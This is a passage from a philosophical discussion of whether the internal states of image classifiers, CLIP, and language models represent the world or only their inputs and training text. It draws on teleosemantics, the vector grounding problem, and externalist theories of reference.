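To apply this to a classifier, we have to ask what its training rewarded. Annotators usually label photographs by looking at them, so the dog affects the label only through the same picture the network receives. Suppose two teams train classifiers on the same 100 blurry photographs, all of which appear to show dogs. The first team asks annotators, who label all 100 "dog". The second takes its labels from tracking collars, which identify 70 of the animals as dogs and 30 as foxes. A network that answers "dog" every time makes no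 mistakes by the first team's labels and 30 by the second's.

If success in training fixes content, the first network has a state for pictures that look like dogs and the second has a state for dogs. This is an inference from how training works. It suggests that training favours states for the things behind the input when the measure of success depends on those things in a way that doesn't go through the input.

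Even then, it isn't obvious what the distant content should be. A frog's state can mean that there is food here now, but a classifier's state can't easily mean that there is a dog here now, because the dog in a training photograph may have died years ago. An annotator would also label a realistic computer-generated picture "dog", although it isn't a picture of any real dog. The content "the picture shows a dog" fits the labels in both cases. A classifier that opens a dog flap could have a state about the animal outside, provided its training depended on which animals got in.

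*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses when the states of a network can be about the world. In a later summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space. They see better prospects in recent models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception, action and success. A robot that is rewarded only when a cup leaves the table can't get the reward from a picture of a cup, however much the picture's pixels resemble those of a real cup.

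### Pictures together with text

CLIP, which matches images with text, turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Its training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. The lists for photographs of dogs and for the word "dog" might therefore both have a high value along the same direction.

A state that takes a high value for both photographs of dogs and text about dogs shows a stronger form of constancy, since photographs and strings of letters have no data in common. Anyone who thinks the state represents a nearer cause, in the input data, must describe that cause as "pixels of one sort or letters of another", and dogs are the obvious link between the two sorts. But the caption "No dogs allowed" may also produce a high value, so the content could be "something to do with dogs" rather than "a dog is present".

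The constancy is also incomplete in practice, at least in models that answer questions about images. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that such models' ability to recall facts about something halved when they had to identify it from an image instead of its name. A model may therefore have one state for a picture of a building and another for its name, with only a weak connection between them. If so, we couldn't argue that a single state represents the building on the grounds that both inputs produce it.

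CLIP's training doesn't provide the missing standard either. If somebody posts a photograph of a plush toy with the caption "my dog", training rewards the network for matching the two, even though the photograph doesn't show a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore say that adding images to a model's training is neither necessary nor sufficient for its states to be about the world. The claim that it isn't necessary is more surprising, because it means that the states of a network trained only on text could be about the world while CLIP's might not be.

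### When the input is text

A language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words in numerical form. If a dog bites a postman and a reporter writes about it, the causal chain from the bite to the model passes through the reporter's beliefs and choice of words. A state in the model might represent the dog, what the reporter believed, or which words tend to occur together.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to cut the cable and answer the islanders itself. But the octopus has never seen a coconut, so its signals for "coconut" seem unlikely to mean anything to it.

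Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question about networks the vector grounding problem, after Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links between words and sensory images and links between words and other words. In their view, only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, answers the question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

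On their account, a state has referential grounding only if it carries information about something in the world and some selection process kept it because it carried that information. They argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text the models are trained on. This link to the world is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books and instruments. They grant that a language model still differs substantially from an animal because it depends on such sources for everything.

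This is a good answer to the claim that a language model has no causal connection to coconuts. The octopus has one too, since coconuts influence what the islanders write. But this answer doesn't solve the distality problem, because a state that carries information about coconuts by way of text covaries with the text at least as closely.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If people reward the more accurate of two answers, training keeps internal states that help to produce accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a minor stage of training could hardly determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well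 a model performs and whether its states have content are separate questions.

The April 2023 preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* made its claim particularly for models fine-tuned on human feedback. The final version (2026) concludes that language models can meet both conditions. It also argues, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough, especially in restricted domains such as board games.

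Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*) collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. A model's states must carry information, affect its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from selection. For the condition on structure, they cite studies of how models represent colours and directions.

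*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, by Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, compares four families of language models with three kinds of vision model. It finds that the arrangement of states in the language models partly converges on that in the vision models, which suggests that text carries some information about how things look. But people also write about red and orange in similar ways, so an arrangement that matches the colours may match patterns in the text equally well.

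Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. They think the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong, but that it is still an interesting question exactly what they represent in it. The five conditions are more useful for showing that a model has representations than for determining whether a state represents the dog or the report about it.

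### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead draw on externalism in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2024). Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In an example from Saul Kripke, many people know of the mathematician Peano only as the man who discovered certain axioms of arithmetic. Someone else discovered those axioms first, yet these people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they learned it from others in a chain that goes back to him.

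A speaker can therefore refer to a thing without having seen it, or even without knowing anything true that singles it out. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model is trained on has the same kind of history, which may be enough for the model's words to refer. If ants happened to trace the name "Peano" in the sand, their marks would have no such history.

This account deals with the distality problem directly, since the chain of speakers leads back to Peano and not just to the latest document that mentions him. It is less clear whether a language model belongs to the chain, because Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did, and critics may doubt that a model has this intention. Cappelen and Dever also favour an externalist account of AI systems, but they think the existing versions are too closely modelled on human beings.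 They try to restate requirements like Kripke's so that a network could meet them.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is also about words, whereas the vehicles considered here are activations. The word "dog" in a model's answer could refer to dogs because English speakers use it that way, even if a state inside the model represents only that "dog" is a likely next word. To extend the conclusion to the state, we would need an argument that the state's function is to contribute the word's meaning and not just the word.

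### Did training select for facts or for text?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to challenge the claim that language models represent the world, focusing on the condition on the history of selection. It concludes that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers.

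We can reconstruct a selection argument for the first half of this conclusion from the way prediction works. Suppose a certain context occurs 100 times in the training text. The next word is "dog" in 90 cases and "fox" in the other 10. If the model gives "dog" a probability p and "fox" the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.9. The formula contains the frequency of each word but nothing about the animals. If the writers had mistaken 20 foxes for dogs, the best value of p would still be 0.9. A frog that catches something inedible goes hungry however much it looked like a fly, but a model that correctly predicts a false sentence pays no penalty.

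A similar calculation supports the claim about fine-tuning. Suppose raters judge 1,000 statements and are wrong about 50 of them. A state that tracked the facts perfectly would match 950 of their judgements, while one that tracked the raters' beliefs would match all 1,000. Training would therefore favour the second state, just as SmartCredit achieved a lower loss by copying the assessors' prejudices.

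Defenders of world-directed content can reply that tracking the world may be the best means of predicting text. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but the state that helped it do this worked by tracking the board. Ordinary text can also describe the same event in many ways, and a model that tracks where the dog is can predict all these descriptions more efficiently than one that stores each sequence of words. This is a strong reply to the claim that a model represents only co-occurrence statistics. But a model can predict a novel in the same way, so it may be tracking the situation a text describes, whether or not that situation is real.

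Another reply is that the argument about raters proves too much, because it would also show that fine-tuned states represent button presses rather than beliefs. A rater's belief affects training only through the button she presses, and she sometimes presses the wrong one, so a state that tracked button presses would fit the ratings even better than one that tracked beliefs. Anyone who thinks the states represent beliefs needs a reason to prefer beliefs to button presses, and that reason may also favor facts over beliefs. For example, if raters look up each answer before they judge it, the facts explain most of their ratings, and the beliefs are a means by which the facts affect training.

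The argument also has less force when no rater's belief is involved. If a computer runs the programs a model writes during training, the reward can depend on whether a program works, regardless of what anyone believes. As with the tracking collars, success then depends on the distant thing through a separate route. This supports the view that a state represents what programs do, but it doesn't similarly support the view that a state represents dogs.

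Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien, because its training differs so much from human learning. A state might track a feature of the world that helps with prediction but that we have no word for. In that case, "dog", "what people believe about dogs" and "where the word *dog* occurs" might all be wrong descriptions of what the state represents.

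The conference paper argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without having states directed at the world, at least when it comes to understanding. The dispute about content therefore doesn't settle how capable or useful a language model is.

### Good conditions for reading

A theorist who prefers optimal conditions to functions has to say which conditions are optimal for a state that only text can produce. Good light and a short distance don't apply to text. The optimal condition might be that the text is true, that it is typical, or that it is the kind raters most often reward.

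Suppose a state occurs in 1,000 passages. Of these, 300 contain a true report that mentions a dog, 50 are false reports about dogs, which most readers believe, and 650 come from novels with dogs in them. The following contents seem most natural under each choice of conditions.

| Optimal conditions | Content of the state | True report | False report that readers believe | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
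| True text | There was a dog | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Typical text | The text describes a dog | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Most rewarded text | A dog that raters would accept here | Correct | Correct | Correct if the user asked for a story |

Requiring the text to be true gives the content we would expect of a state about the world, but "true" is a semantic term. We could replace it with a list of files, such as the articles in a reliable encyclopedia, though we would have chosen those files because they are true. The requirement also doesn't rule out the rival content, because every dog reported in a true text was really there. "There was a dog" and "the text describes a dog" therefore fit the state equally well.

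If we take typical text to be the training text, we can specify it without semantic terms. In this collection, the probability of a real dog given the state is 0.30, while the probability that the text describes a dog is 1. Removing the novels raises the probability of a real dog to 300/350, or 0.86, which is still below 1. If the state therefore represents that the text describes a dog, it is correct for every story and every false report, and it would be wrong only if it occurred in a passage that described no dog.

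Raters may reward a story on one occasion and not on another. They will accept an invented dog if a user asks for a bedtime story, but if she asks what bit the postman, they will accept a dog only if they believe a dog bit him. The optimal conditions therefore depend on what raters want, just as good light for a photograph depends on what people want to see in it.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related conclusion about whole models. He argues that, in the sense in which a scientific model represents its subject, they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. People mostly use the models, he says, to generate fictitious instances of this class. This makes the makers' standards, which allow for both reports and stories, the natural source of optimal conditions, though it doesn't tell us the content of a single state.

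All three choices assume that the state represents something as true. On that assumption, the state seems to be either mistaken or merely about text when the model processes a novel. But a person who reads a novel can think of a dog without believing that there is one, and her thought is neither mistaken nor about words. The model's state could likewise mean "dog" in both reports and novels, while another state marks the situation as real or invented. Researchers could test this by changing each state separately. If changing the first makes the model treat the dog as a cat in both kinds of text, and changing the second makes it treat a novel's dog as real, we would have some reason to think that the first state doesn't mean "there was a dog". We would still have to explain why it represents dogs and not descriptions of dogs.
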